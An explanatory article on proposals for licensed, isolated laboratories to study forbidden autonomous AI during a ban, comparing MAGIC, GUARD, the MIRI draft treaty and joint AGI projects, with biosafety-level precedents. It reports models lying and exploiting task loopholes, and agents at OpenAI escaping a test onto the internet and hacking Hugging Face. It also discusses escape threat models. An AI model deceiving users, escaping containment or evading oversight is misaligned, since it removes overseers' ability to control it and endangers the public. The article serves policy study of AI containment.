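# Licensed secure laboratories for studying autonomous AI during a ban

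## What a ban would forbid and why a licensed laboratory is proposed

A licensed laboratory for autonomous AI is a proposed research site where a few accredited scientists could build or study AI systems that the law forbids everywhere else. They would work in isolation and under supervision, usually international. The proposal makes sense only as an exception to a national or international ban on developing general autonomous AI or superintelligence. As of December 2026, no country has such a ban in force, and nobody has built such a laboratory. The evidence on whether one would work comes from designs on paper and from fields that already handle dangerous research.

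### The systems in question

Developers train a modern AI model by running enormous amounts of data through a neural network and adjusting the numbers inside it, called model weights, until its outputs improve. A large model has hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, whose paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets out a draft treaty. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. The difference between training and inference matters when drafting a law because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive chips, but the resulting weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

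The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, it used. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

Nobody writes a model's weights by hand or can read them as a programmer reads code. Scher and colleagues hold that no one can say with any certainty why a model made a particular choice, or how it would act in situations unlike its training. This is the root of the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Developers can reward good behaviour in training and test for bad behaviour afterwards, but they cannot set a model's goals directly. Despite their efforts, current models still sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in a task.

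Misalignment matters more as systems act more on their own. An autonomous agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. For example, an agent asked to repair a program reads the code, changes it, runs the tests and tries again until they pass. Scher and colleagues use "superintelligence" to mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It does not yet exist. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a less capable system, at about human level across cognitive tasks.

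"Human level" is a vague standard for a statute. *Keep the Future Human*, the long essay that contains *How to not build AGI* (2025), gives a more workable account of AGI. Its author, Anthony Aguirre, heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for limits on AI. He treats AGI as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and considers a system most dangerous when it has a high degree of all three. A system can be very strong in one of these and still be a tool.

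A ban of the kind Aguirre has in mind would allow AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, because it does one difficult job better than people but has no generality and almost no autonomy. The ban would forbid a general agent that could take over AI research, designing and training more capable successors with no person in charge. Scher and colleagues want development to stop before anyone builds such an agent, because they fear a feedback loop in which AI systems produce substantially superhuman ones within months or a few years.

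Most AI people now use falls between AlphaFold and that agent. It is general and often autonomous for hours at a time. Whether a ban would cover it depends on exactly what the ban forbids.

### Choosing what to forbid

The narrowest ban would forbid only superintelligence. Leahy and Alfour argue for this in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation*, on behalf of the campaign group ControlAI. They distinguish superintelligence from its "precursors", the chips, techniques and existing models needed to build it. Because precursors have large military, scientific and economic uses (AlphaFold is one of their examples), Leahy and Alfour propose that states regulate and monitor them and prohibit only superintelligence itself. Under such a ban, a laboratory would need an exemption to build or run superintelligence, but not to study today's agents.

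The drafting of one American bill shows that the line between banned and permitted systems can be hard to draw. An early summary by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed to outlaw systems whose abilities "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to that point. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its model Astra on 3 September 2026, the day Sanders and Casar announced the plan, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as AGI. With "match" in the statute, a prosecutor could have argued that a product already on the market was illegal.

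Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill the two lawmakers introduced on 23 September covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The bill also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This second test creates a difficulty because somebody has to examine a system to find out whether it has that ability.

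A ban on general autonomous agents would reach much further. It would cover research that thousands of engineers now do routinely, and each alignment experiment on a capable agent would need a licence. Aguirre is wary of prohibiting so much. He wants prohibitions to have definitions "as crisp as possible" and practical verification and enforcement, and he reserves them mainly for a runaway to superintelligence. He would have strong institutions manage powerful general systems, since these already exist and come with many grey areas. Autonomy is especially awkward to prohibit because it comes in degrees, and a user can often increase it by giving a finished model more tools and interrupting it less.

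Legislators can avoid arguing about minds by setting a compute ceiling, a legal limit on the computation used to train or run a model. Computation is easy to count and audit, as Aguirre points out, and large amounts of it are scarce. The Sanders and Casar bill uses a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations to decide which systems its temporary pause covers, and the MIRI draft sets a lower limit for its prohibition.

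A ceiling on computation is clear but poorly targeted. It would require a licence for a large but harmless model but, if it covered only training, not for an experiment that let an existing agent act freely on a network for a month. The same number of operations also produces a more capable model every year. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, that the early language model GPT-2 may have cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and that an equivalent costs about $73 today. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research into better algorithms. An alignment researcher might then need permission for work that uses very little computation.

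Sanders had earlier introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 4214* (2026), a March bill that would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes safeguards against AI's dangers. Leahy and Alfour object that companies could move abroad, or keep improving their algorithms in the data centres they already have. A construction ban also leaves every experiment in an existing building lawful, so a licensed laboratory would have nothing to be exempt from.

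### Calls for prohibition and the replies

The best-known appeal, organised by the Future of Life Institute, dates from 22 October 2025, when Bloomberg reported it in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the American left and right.

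The institute published a US poll alongside the statement. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64% of respondents wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported unregulated development. The poll deserves some caution because it came from the campaign itself. Signatories also disagreed somewhat about what they had signed. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

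In 2026 the appeals turned into proposals for treaties and bills. In June, Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, called for a treaty in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026). He argues that AI's abilities are growing far faster than anyone's understanding of them, and that a technical solution would not be enough, because even if one scientist solved alignment, nothing would stop another company or country from rushing ahead without the solution. He thinks enforcement is possible for now, because one company in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips and one in the Netherlands makes the machines that print them. Better algorithms and smaller hardware could end that within years. He also counts more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada who want binding limits, up to a ban. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported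 that there were bills in both the US and the UK by early September. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act without waiting for "another warning shot".

The Sanders and Casar bill is the most concrete of these efforts. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI work until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote rules. Some violations would carry prison terms of up to 20 years. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. Its chances in a Republican-controlled Congress were poor from the start, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

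That same week AI dominated the opening of the UN General Assembly. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, called for "responsible pacing", and Finland and Norway led a group of 22 states in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre (2026), who reports this in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the speeches and asked for more practical measures, including a halt to recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving AI systems) and licences that companies would have to obtain before developing a system. Such a licence is a condition on ordinary business, like a drug company's, whereas a licensed laboratory's licence would permit work that is a crime for everybody else.

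Pacing and human control fall far short of prohibition, and the US government has rejected even an international scheme. A treaty that needs both the United States and China, as the MIRI draft does, currently has no visible way of being signed.

Some prominent scientists see no need for a ban. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) describes the view of a Turing Award winner who was formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports in Korean that LeCun, speaking in Seoul on 12 October, opposed slowing AI down and called an AI takeover science fiction. He argues that AI advances gradually and in many fields at once, so no system with superhuman powers will suddenly appear and take control. With proper safety standards, he said, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. If he is right, a ban would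 prevent very little, and a licensed laboratory would be an expensive way to do ordinary research. He does say that today's systems mostly reproduce existing human knowledge except in mathematics and software development, and software is a large exception for anyone worried about AI that automates AI research.

### The problem a laboratory is meant to solve

The October 2025 signatories and Scher and colleagues at MIRI all want a ban to last until people know how to build superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. Researchers would have to produce that knowledge while the ban was in force. Almost any ban would still allow much of the work, including theory and experiments on small models. But Scher and colleagues expect that far harder alignment problems will appear only at advanced levels of capability, where humanity could not recover from a failure.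 If so, the ban would forbid the systems that alignment researchers could learn the most from.

Researchers disagree on whether alignment work requires studying autonomous AI. Some doubt that lessons from weak models will apply to strong ones, while others expect theory and work on permitted models to be enough.

Building a forbidden system to study it brings back part of the danger. Once the training run ends, the weights exist, and the system might escape by copying itself or acting outside the laboratory without permission. People might leak the weights, code or know-how. A host government might also attempt treaty breakout, using the chips and staff it lawfully has to race to a forbidden system before other states could stop it.

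In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped during a test at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Aguirre recounts in his UN statement. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes more than 1,000 agents at OpenAI that found their own way onto the internet, and reports that the company took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Both accounts come from people campaigning for restrictions. Still, these agents fell well short of superintelligence, and they belonged to one of the best-funded developers in the world.

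Even a permanent ban, which would need no research to bring it to an end, would not entirely avoid the problem. Under the Sanders and Casar plan, a federal agency would monitor advanced systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise the removal of those capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence it found. Its officials would need a secure place to do this work and enough experience with dangerous systems to recognise one.

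Proposals for such a place range from MAGIC, a single laboratory for the whole world, to narrow exceptions written into a treaty.

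## The main proposals, from one world laboratory to narrow exceptions

The idea of confining the most dangerous AI research to one site reached a wide public in April 2023, when Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, proposed it in the *Financial Times*. He argued that the world must slow the race to "God-like AI", his name for a superintelligent computer that learns on its own and can transform the world around it. Under his "island" proposal, experts could try to build such a system in a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks, and the law would forbid everyone else to try. A system could leave for commercial use only after the experts had proved it safe. His precedent was CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which governments have run jointly for decades without a profit motive.

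Hogarth's island was an image for newspaper readers, with no budget, voting rules or test of safety. Later designs supply some of these details. They differ on what the law would forbid outside the laboratories, what researchers could do inside them, who would govern them, how many there would be, and whether staff could build new systems or only study existing ones.

### MAGIC, a legal monopoly

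*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) is the best-known detailed plan for a single world laboratory. It proposes one international institution with the sole legal right to develop advanced AI. Everyone else would face a moratorium on training runs above a compute ceiling. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud, would still be allowed outside the institution. Member states would order cloud-computing companies to refuse runs above the ceiling, which should be fairly simple at first because these companies already track the size of their customers' runs. Later, they would also keep a directory of AI chips and deny exports to states that stayed out or broke the rules.

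Hausenloy and colleagues argue for a monopoly because they think testing a model once it exists, as many proposals for regulating AI do, is too late. They say a system can gain abilities rapidly during training, so somebody must watch the run as it happens and be able to abort it. They conclude that this takes one centralised facility and a halt everywhere else. That conclusion goes further than their argument supports, because constant oversight requires only a small number of sites, and they later allow for several themselves.

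Their better argument is about competition. Safer designs are likely to be weaker or more expensive, a disadvantage they call a "safety tax", whereas connecting a system to the internet and giving it more computing power makes it more capable and easier to sell. A careful laboratory would therefore lose to careless rivals, but could accept the safety tax if it had none. This means MAGIC makes little sense before a ban, because until then it would only add a slow developer to the competition.

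Researchers at MAGIC would begin by experimenting with the largest existing models, which in 2023 meant systems at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4. Before building anything bigger, they would change the design to make the system easier to interpret and to limit what it could do. Their first target would be a provably safe model about as capable as existing ones. If they succeeded, they could slowly build more capable models. If they could not prove safety, MAGIC would "stop building and wait for new evidence and breakthroughs".

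Hausenloy and colleagues do not say who would judge a proof of safety or what it would have to contain, although the safety of the whole scheme depends on this stopping rule. They also admit that there is little evidence so far for the safer designs they want to try. One candidate, called cognitive emulation, would imitate human reasoning so that a system's limits are easier to predict. Another would separate a system's model of the world from the parts that plan and act. They expect ordinary opaque models with more computing power to outperform designs like these.

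If MAGIC followed its own rule strictly, it might stop at the first stage and stay there for years. Supporters of a ban could accept that, but governments that had joined for the benefits might press for the work to continue. "The largest current models" of 2023 were mostly chatbots, while a consortium founded today would begin with far more capable agents. Its first experiments would therefore carry more risk than those Hausenloy and colleagues had in mind.

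The proposal is not quite consistent about what the laboratory would do first. Its safety programme starts with general models, but according to its discussion of benefits, the first results would come from narrow scientific systems that extend the achievements of AlphaFold, and general-purpose AI would follow only if the systems prove sufficiently safe. The two programmes could run side by side, but they would need different staff. Only the work on general models needs an exemption from the ban, so anyone could work on the narrow systems outside the laboratory.

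The proposal only outlines how MAGIC would be governed. A treaty would create it. Powerful states such as the United States and China could lead it, and every other country could join. All members would share the scientific and economic gains. Hausenloy and colleagues recognize that openness conflicts with security, and suggest broad participation in the moratorium but narrow participation in the most advanced research. They would put the site, which would be among the most secure on Earth, in a neutral country such as Singapore. They do not say how members would vote, who would appoint the director or what would happen if two large members disagreed. These are large gaps for a body with a monopoly on what may be the world's most powerful technology.

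As a fallback, Hausenloy and colleagues consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. They worry that a single laboratory with one research programme may pursue the wrong idea for years, and that several groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress. They concede that a network would be harder to secure and control. Each extra site employs more people who could leak weights, and may give another host government the means to break out of the treaty. But a second laboratory could check the first one's claim that a system is safe, which would be difficult under a monopoly. Hausenloy and colleagues also mention a "compute bank", a central stock of computing power that researchers could use remotely, and they would let theoretical and technical safety research continue outside MAGIC.

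The MAGIC proposal cites CERN and ITER, an international fusion experiment in France, as precedents for concentrating research in one place. These comparisons are of limited help because MAGIC would have to stop companies and governments that could afford to compete and would often want to. CERN has the largest particle accelerator because no single country wants to pay for another, and nobody has to stop physicists elsewhere from building one.

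### The laboratory as regulator

A few weeks later, Miotti proposed the idea to governments preparing for Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) keeps MAGIC as the world's only AGI project but also makes it a regulator.

The proposal sets two ceilings. Only MAGIC could develop AI above the higher one. Between the two, a company could go ahead if it gave a MAGIC-certified regulator positive evidence that its system kept the risk of extinction acceptably low. Below the lower ceiling, developers would carry on as before. MAGIC would set the higher ceiling and lower it as algorithms improved. It would also maintain a "kill switch", meaning the monitoring, alarms and legal powers to halt a training run or withdraw a model in an emergency. Governments would hold regular drills. In one example, officials would contact OpenAI and take ChatGPT offline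 for a few minutes to test the procedure.

Under this arrangement, the only organisation exempt from the ceiling would also set it. MAGIC's researchers would have some interest in keeping the ceiling low for others and in judging their own work safe. As a safeguard, *Taking control* would let MAGIC build powerful systems only when both its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that it could do so safely. But world leaders would have to rely heavily on those researchers to understand the evidence. A separate body for inspection and licensing would be a better check.

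A more basic objection to the exemption is that legislators would set a ceiling because nobody, including an international laboratory, knows how to build safely above it. If the ceiling were so low that crossing it was clearly safe, states would want to cross it for their own projects. If it were high enough that crossing it was dangerous, crossing it inside MAGIC would be dangerous too. A defender can answer that danger comes in degrees, and that a patient team with good security and no competitors runs a smaller risk than several companies in a race. That seems right for systems a little above the ceiling, but it is a weak reply for a system that could defeat the security.

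Miotti and Wasil require a positive demonstration of safety, but concede that AI experts do not yet know how to provide one. They nevertheless hoped for quick progress, with one country imposing a national ceiling, a second summit considering a treaty after six months, and most of the major AI powers signing within twelve months, but none of this happened.

A companion text, *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap*, contains the ceiling, emergency plans and a promise to negotiate an enforcement agency, but it leaves out MAGIC. The same campaigners had therefore already written the prohibition without the laboratory.

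### GUARD and a laboratory by protocol

In 2024 Miotti and others at ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan in three phases. In the first, countries would pass laws meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, they would create international institutions strong enough to survive rivalry between states. One of these is GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development. In the third, scientists would lay the foundations for powerful AI that stays under human control.

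GUARD is much like MAGIC, in that it would be a joint research organisation for the treaty's members, protected by a ban on competitors. But the plan for GUARD sets out the ban in more detail. For example, it would forbid AI systems from improving other AI systems. This rule would apply to "found systems", meaning those that a computer discovers by mathematical optimisation rather than those a human writes by hand. Nearly all modern AI fits that description, so the rule would end much present-day development, including work on systems far from superintelligence.

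In the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti discusses why nobody can precisely predict what a future AI will be able to do, and describes what a mature science of intelligence would look like. If that science let researchers forecast a system's abilities before training it, a licensed laboratory could decide whether an experiment was acceptable without first creating the hazard. Some of this research could probably start on small, lawful models.

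MAGIC, *Taking control* and *A Narrow Path* all come from Miotti and his collaborators, who refined one idea across them, so they should not count as three independent endorsements of a world laboratory.

The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation, recommends a general treaty with a supporting protocol for each major problem. It sorts AI by risk and would allow very high-risk development only in an international joint laboratory. The treaty's structure has a practical advantage over MAGIC's because states could sign the general convention first and negotiate the laboratory's location, budget and staff later in a separate protocol.

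### The MIRI draft and its carve-outs

The treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed in November 2025 would not create a world laboratory. They mention a joint global project as one of the strategies that others have suggested, but reject it for now because nobody knows how to align advanced AI, "including regulators or an international standards body". Running the project internationally would therefore not make its AI any safer. They would prevent superintelligence first and consider how to build it later. They published the proposal again in July 2026, in the proceedings of the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

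Two bodies would run the agreement. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China alone, would set policy, adopt the budget and approve challenge inspections, all by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would do the daily work, including tracking chips, checking how their owners use them and classifying research. The Council would appoint the technical body's Director-General for four years, renewable once, and could recall the Director-General at any time. Either Council member could veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries that joined the treaty could take part in some debates but would have no vote on the Council unless it expanded.

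The small Council is openly less inclusive than MAGIC is meant to be. Scher and colleagues defend it on the grounds that it reflects where power over AI lies, and they think it can react faster. But it gives smaller members little say over research that could affect them as much as anyone.

The fourth paragraph of the article on training matters most for a licensed laboratory. It lets the technical body authorise "carveouts" for driverless cars, medical uses, "safety evaluations" and anything else the Director-General judges safe. A carve-out may permit training above the treaty's upper limit, under the technical body's oversight. It may also create a presumption of approval for runs between the monitoring threshold and that limit.

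A carve-out would not need the two Council members' advance approval, but either could veto it. An American laboratory with a carve-out could therefore operate only as long as China tolerated it, and vice versa. The draft presumes that unauthorised development in breach of its limits aims at superintelligence, and it allows parties to respond with sanctions or, as a last resort, force, to attempts to build it. An authorisation would lift that presumption and might protect the laboratory from attack.

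As written, the clause probably does not cover a laboratory that builds dangerous agents to study them. The Director-General must deem an activity safe, and these experiments are of interest because nobody knows beforehand whether they are. "Safety evaluations" might include training a model with a known defect to see whether tests can find it. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account of the treaty for general readers, describes the exceptions as specialised training runs, such as those for narrow safety or medical purposes, which also suggests a limited scope. Because the clause belongs to the rules on training, it may not lift the separate restrictions on research into better algorithms. A team might therefore have permission for a large training run but not for the new method it wanted to test.

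The clause does not cover superintelligence, because the treaty's first article forbids developing it "by any means" and has no exception. The Council would have to amend the agreement by consensus to permit it.

Each carve-out covers an activity, so the draft doesn't specify how many laboratories there may be or who owns them. A company, a university or a ministry could apply. Outside the carve-outs, the technical body comes closest to running a licensed laboratory. Its officials could test lawfully trained models at its own facilities or at monitored data centres to learn whether the limits still prevent models from gaining dangerous abilities. They would not build new models in this role. Researchers elsewhere could also keep running many older models, including some trained above the limit before the treaty.

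Scher and colleagues allow for a shared project eventually. They list conditions that might justify lifting the restrictions: an alignment field with a record of solving problems over several years, a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and "the creation of a globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution". Under the MAGIC proposal, an international laboratory would work on solving alignment, whereas Scher and colleagues want most of the solution before such a laboratory starts.

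That order is safer but harder to complete, because the alignment field would have to build its record on permitted models, which may not show the hardest problems. The treaty leaves the final judgement to the Council, which is reasonable for a decision that may be decades away. But once the Council began approving more capable systems, the halt would become a managed slowdown, and the treaty has few rules for that stage.

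Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July plan for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, in which several companies in several countries would move towards superintelligence carefully, over perhaps a decade instead of one year. The work would be legal, so no laboratory would need an exemption, and governments would supervise the whole industry.

### Projects to build AGI together

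Plans for joint AGI projects can look like MAGIC, since they also involve governments, shared facilities and tight security, but their goal is to build AGI. A licensed laboratory exists to learn about systems that a ban keeps out of general use, and it may succeed without ever building a stronger one.

Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its paper *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* describes a project that several governments would sponsor and oversee, with the explicit aim of building AGI and then superintelligence. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task that people can do, more cheaply than human experts. It concentrates on a coalition of democratic countries that includes the United States, and so, unlike MAGIC and the MIRI draft, does not make China a founding partner.

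The proposal is modeled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental satellite consortium that began in 1964. The United States led in the technology and held the largest share, but other countries invested, used the network and had a voice in running it. This model is appealing for AI because the United States is more likely to share a project that it still largely leads. However, Intelsat's members were sharing a useful service whose failure would have cost them money. An AI project would also need a procedure for deciding that a system is too dangerous for anyone to build, which Intelsat did not need for its satellites.

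Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* compares its proposal with three main alternatives: a project by the US government alone, private companies under regulation, and a global project under the United Nations. All three lead to AGI. The international project may reasonably appeal to someone who expects AGI soon whatever governments do, because it spreads power more widely, but anyone who thinks a ban is achievable would want a ban included among the alternatives.

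Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, proposed a "CERN for AI" in 2024. It would pool the resources of many countries and companies to develop advanced AI in one civilian project, possibly spread over several sites, with the aim of making the technology safe and secure and serving the global interest. Miotti and Wasil also call MAGIC a "CERN for AI", so a politician who endorses the phrase could mean either a joint project to build AGI or the single exception to a ban on it.

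### Whether a shared laboratory distracts from a treaty

A "CERN for AI" may distract from what supporters of a ban need most, which is a treaty with inspectors who can find hidden chips and stop illegal training. A laboratory is more attractive to announce. Ministers can promise money, compete to host it and call this international cooperation, while companies continue as before. If the treaty then failed, there would be one more advanced developer and still no restraint on the others.

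The best reply, from Hausenloy and colleagues, is that the laboratory gives states a reason to sign. Most countries have no leading AI company and little influence over those that exist. Membership would give them a voice and a share of the benefits, and a larger membership would make the moratorium more effective. *Taking control* also puts the national ceiling before MAGIC, so the laboratory need not delay the prohibition.

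The reply is more convincing for the distant benefits than for the early ones. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC's first rewards to be scientific advances from narrow systems, but their moratorium leaves narrow systems legal everywhere, so a country could have those advances without a world laboratory. The rewards that only MAGIC could offer depend on safe general AI, which may take decades or never arrive. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, members could own, buy and use AI chips under supervision, and non-members could not import them. This incentive is more immediate because governments would feel the loss of chips within a few years.

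The objection is therefore strong if governments set up the laboratory before they agree on a ban, but much weaker if they add it afterwards. Miotti himself put the prohibition first when he called for a treaty in 2026.

### The designs side by side

The last two rows describe joint AGI projects, which are not licensed laboratories in the sense of the others.

| Design | Forbidden outside | Allowed inside | Who governs | Sites | New systems or existing ones |
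|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hogarth's island (2023) | Attempts to build "God-like AI" | Attempts to build it, with release only after proof of safety | Governments jointly, as at CERN | One | New |
| MAGIC (2023) | Training above a compute ceiling | Experiments on existing models, then gradual development of safer ones | Treaty members; no voting rules | One, or fewer than ten as a fallback | Both; building stops if safety is not shown |
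| MAGIC in *Taking control* (2023) | Training above the higher of two ceilings | Safety research, then development if the evidence supports it | Treaty members; MAGIC is also a regulator | One institution | Both |
| GUARD (2024) | Superintelligence and AI that improves AI | Joint research towards controllable AI | Treaty members | One institution | New, under international control |
| MIRI draft (2025) | Superintelligence, training above a ceiling and some research | Activities covered by a carve-out | Technical body, subject to a US or Chinese veto | No set number | Mostly existing; new ones if a carve-out allows the training |
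| Forethought's project | Not defined by a ban | Development of AGI, then superintelligence | Democratic coalition including the US | One project | New |
| Brundage's "CERN for AI" (2024) | Not defined by a ban | Civilian development of advanced AI | Many countries and companies | One project, possibly at several sites | New |

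## Grading facilities by hazard on the model of biosafety levels

Experiments at a licensed laboratory would vary widely in danger. Applying the strictest safeguards to all of them would waste money and years, while a single moderate standard would be too weak for the most dangerous ones. Microbiologists deal with the same problem by grading laboratories from 1 to 4, and AI researchers have more than once borrowed that scheme, or at least its name.

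### How the four levels work

The standard American guide to laboratory biosafety is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its core principle is that staff first assess the risk of the planned work, then choose precautions to match.

The assessment has six steps, according to *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021) from ABSA International, an association of biosafety professionals. Staff first consider how the organism infects people, how ill it makes them and whether a treatment exists. Next they consider the procedure, since spinning a culture in a centrifuge, unlike storing it in a freezer, can throw droplets into the air. They then choose a biosafety level and any extra precautions. Guidance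 from Stony Brook University covers the remaining steps, in which a biosafety specialist and a committee review the choice, the head of the laboratory checks that staff are competent and equipment is sound, and everyone revisits the assessment regularly.

Each level adds to the one below it:

- Level 1 suits well-understood organisms that rarely make healthy adults ill. It requires little more than gloves, handwashing and no eating at the bench.
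- Level 2 is for organisms that cause human disease and pose a moderate risk. Staff limit who may enter, and do anything that might splash inside a ventilated cabinet.
- Level 3 is for germs that can kill people who inhale them. The laboratory has two consecutive self-closing doors, and its ventilation draws air inwards.
- Level 4 is for diseases that spread through the air, are frequently fatal and have no vaccine or treatment. Staff enter a sealed shell through airlocks, usually in full-body suits with their own air supply, and shower on the way out. They decontaminate all waste before it leaves.

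A biosafety level is assigned to a particular kind of work, so the same organism can be handled at different levels. For example, the CDC recommends level 3 for large or highly concentrated cultures of anthrax, but a hospital can handle a patient's sample under less strict conditions. A draft of the WHO's laboratory manual warns that earlier editions led readers to assume that an organism's risk group determines the laboratory's level. The actual risk also depends on the procedure and the staff's competence.

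### Who can open and close a biological laboratory

BMBL is advisory, so ignoring it does not automatically break any law. Legal force comes mostly from the Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC runs with the US Department of Agriculture. An institution that wants to keep a pathogen or toxin (an "agent") on the programme's list must describe it, along with the people, rooms and work involved. Inspectors then visit, and if they are satisfied, the programme issues a certificate for that work only. The institution must normally renew the certificate at least every three years.

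At the end of 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered institutions, and only eight could work at biosafety level 4. Five of those belonged to the federal government and none was a company. Officials carried out 196 inspections that year and approved 126 new research objectives and 551 changes to existing ones. A licensed AI laboratory would probably need frequent amendments too, since researchers rarely finish with the experiment they first described. In 2025 the program issued 164 final inspection reports, taking 19 working days on average, and an AI project can change a great deal in that time.

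The Federal Select Agent Program can suspend a registration when a breach presents an imminent danger, and revoke it when an institution is unwilling or unable to follow the rules, according to its *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*. It did neither in 2024, but it can act against powerful institutions. In 2019 the CDC halted research on dangerous pathogens at the US Army's main infectious disease laboratory after finding biosafety lapses there, Williams reports in *CDC Shuts Down Army Lab's Disease Research*.

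A laboratory's owner can also close it. Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.-Led HHS Has Shut Down Federal Lab* reports that the US health department ordered a level-4 facility in Maryland to stop all experiments by 29 April 2025. Almost a year later, members of Congress were still asking when the stoppage had ended and what an FBI investigation had found, according to the Office of Senator Van Hollen's *Van Hollen, Alsobrooks, McClain Delaney Press Trump Administration*. If a host government closed an international AI laboratory with so little explanation, its treaty partners could reasonably wonder what was happening inside.

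American registration also has gaps. The list leaves out some pathogens that require level-3 precautions, and a separate NIH policy covers only institutions that receive federal money for certain genetic experiments. *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that some laboratories working with level-3 pathogens are therefore not registered with the US government. A ban that listed dangerous AI models by name would have the same weakness, and new models appear far more often than new pathogens.

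No international body accredits level-4 laboratories. There were 51 in operation by early 2023, with 18 more planned or under construction, according to King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023). States are supposed to declare them each year under the Biological Weapons Convention, but many submit no declaration. Outside auditors can check laboratories against ISO 35001, an international management standard, but adopting it is voluntary. The labels can also be unreliable. King's College London found 57 laboratories that call themselves "BSL3+", a grade with no agreed meaning and little evidence that its extra precautions are adequate.

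Only two repositories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still hold the smallpox virus. The WHO supervises the research there and inspects both sites every two years. A licensed AI laboratory would be more like these repositories than like an ordinary level-4 site, because its work would be forbidden everywhere else and other states would want to inspect the laboratory themselves.

### Asilomar and the weakened bacterium

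The CDC traces BMBL's four classes to an earlier booklet that sorted microbes by hazard. A second idea, just as important for AI, came from a dispute over genetic engineering.

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms). They worried, for example, about putting genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance into bacteria that did not already have them. The moratorium was voluntary, and scientists largely kept to it. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that rose with the estimated risk. They advised against some experiments altogether. In June 1976 the NIH turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines, which bound the researchers it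 funded.

The guidelines combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment ranged from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one. Biological containment meant doing the work in a bacterium too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The EK2 grade required that no more than one in 100 million bacteria be able to survive and pass on the spliced DNA under natural conditions. Roy Curtiss at the University of Alabama built the best-known strain, χ1776, which needed a nutrient that the human gut does not supply and died on contact with bile.

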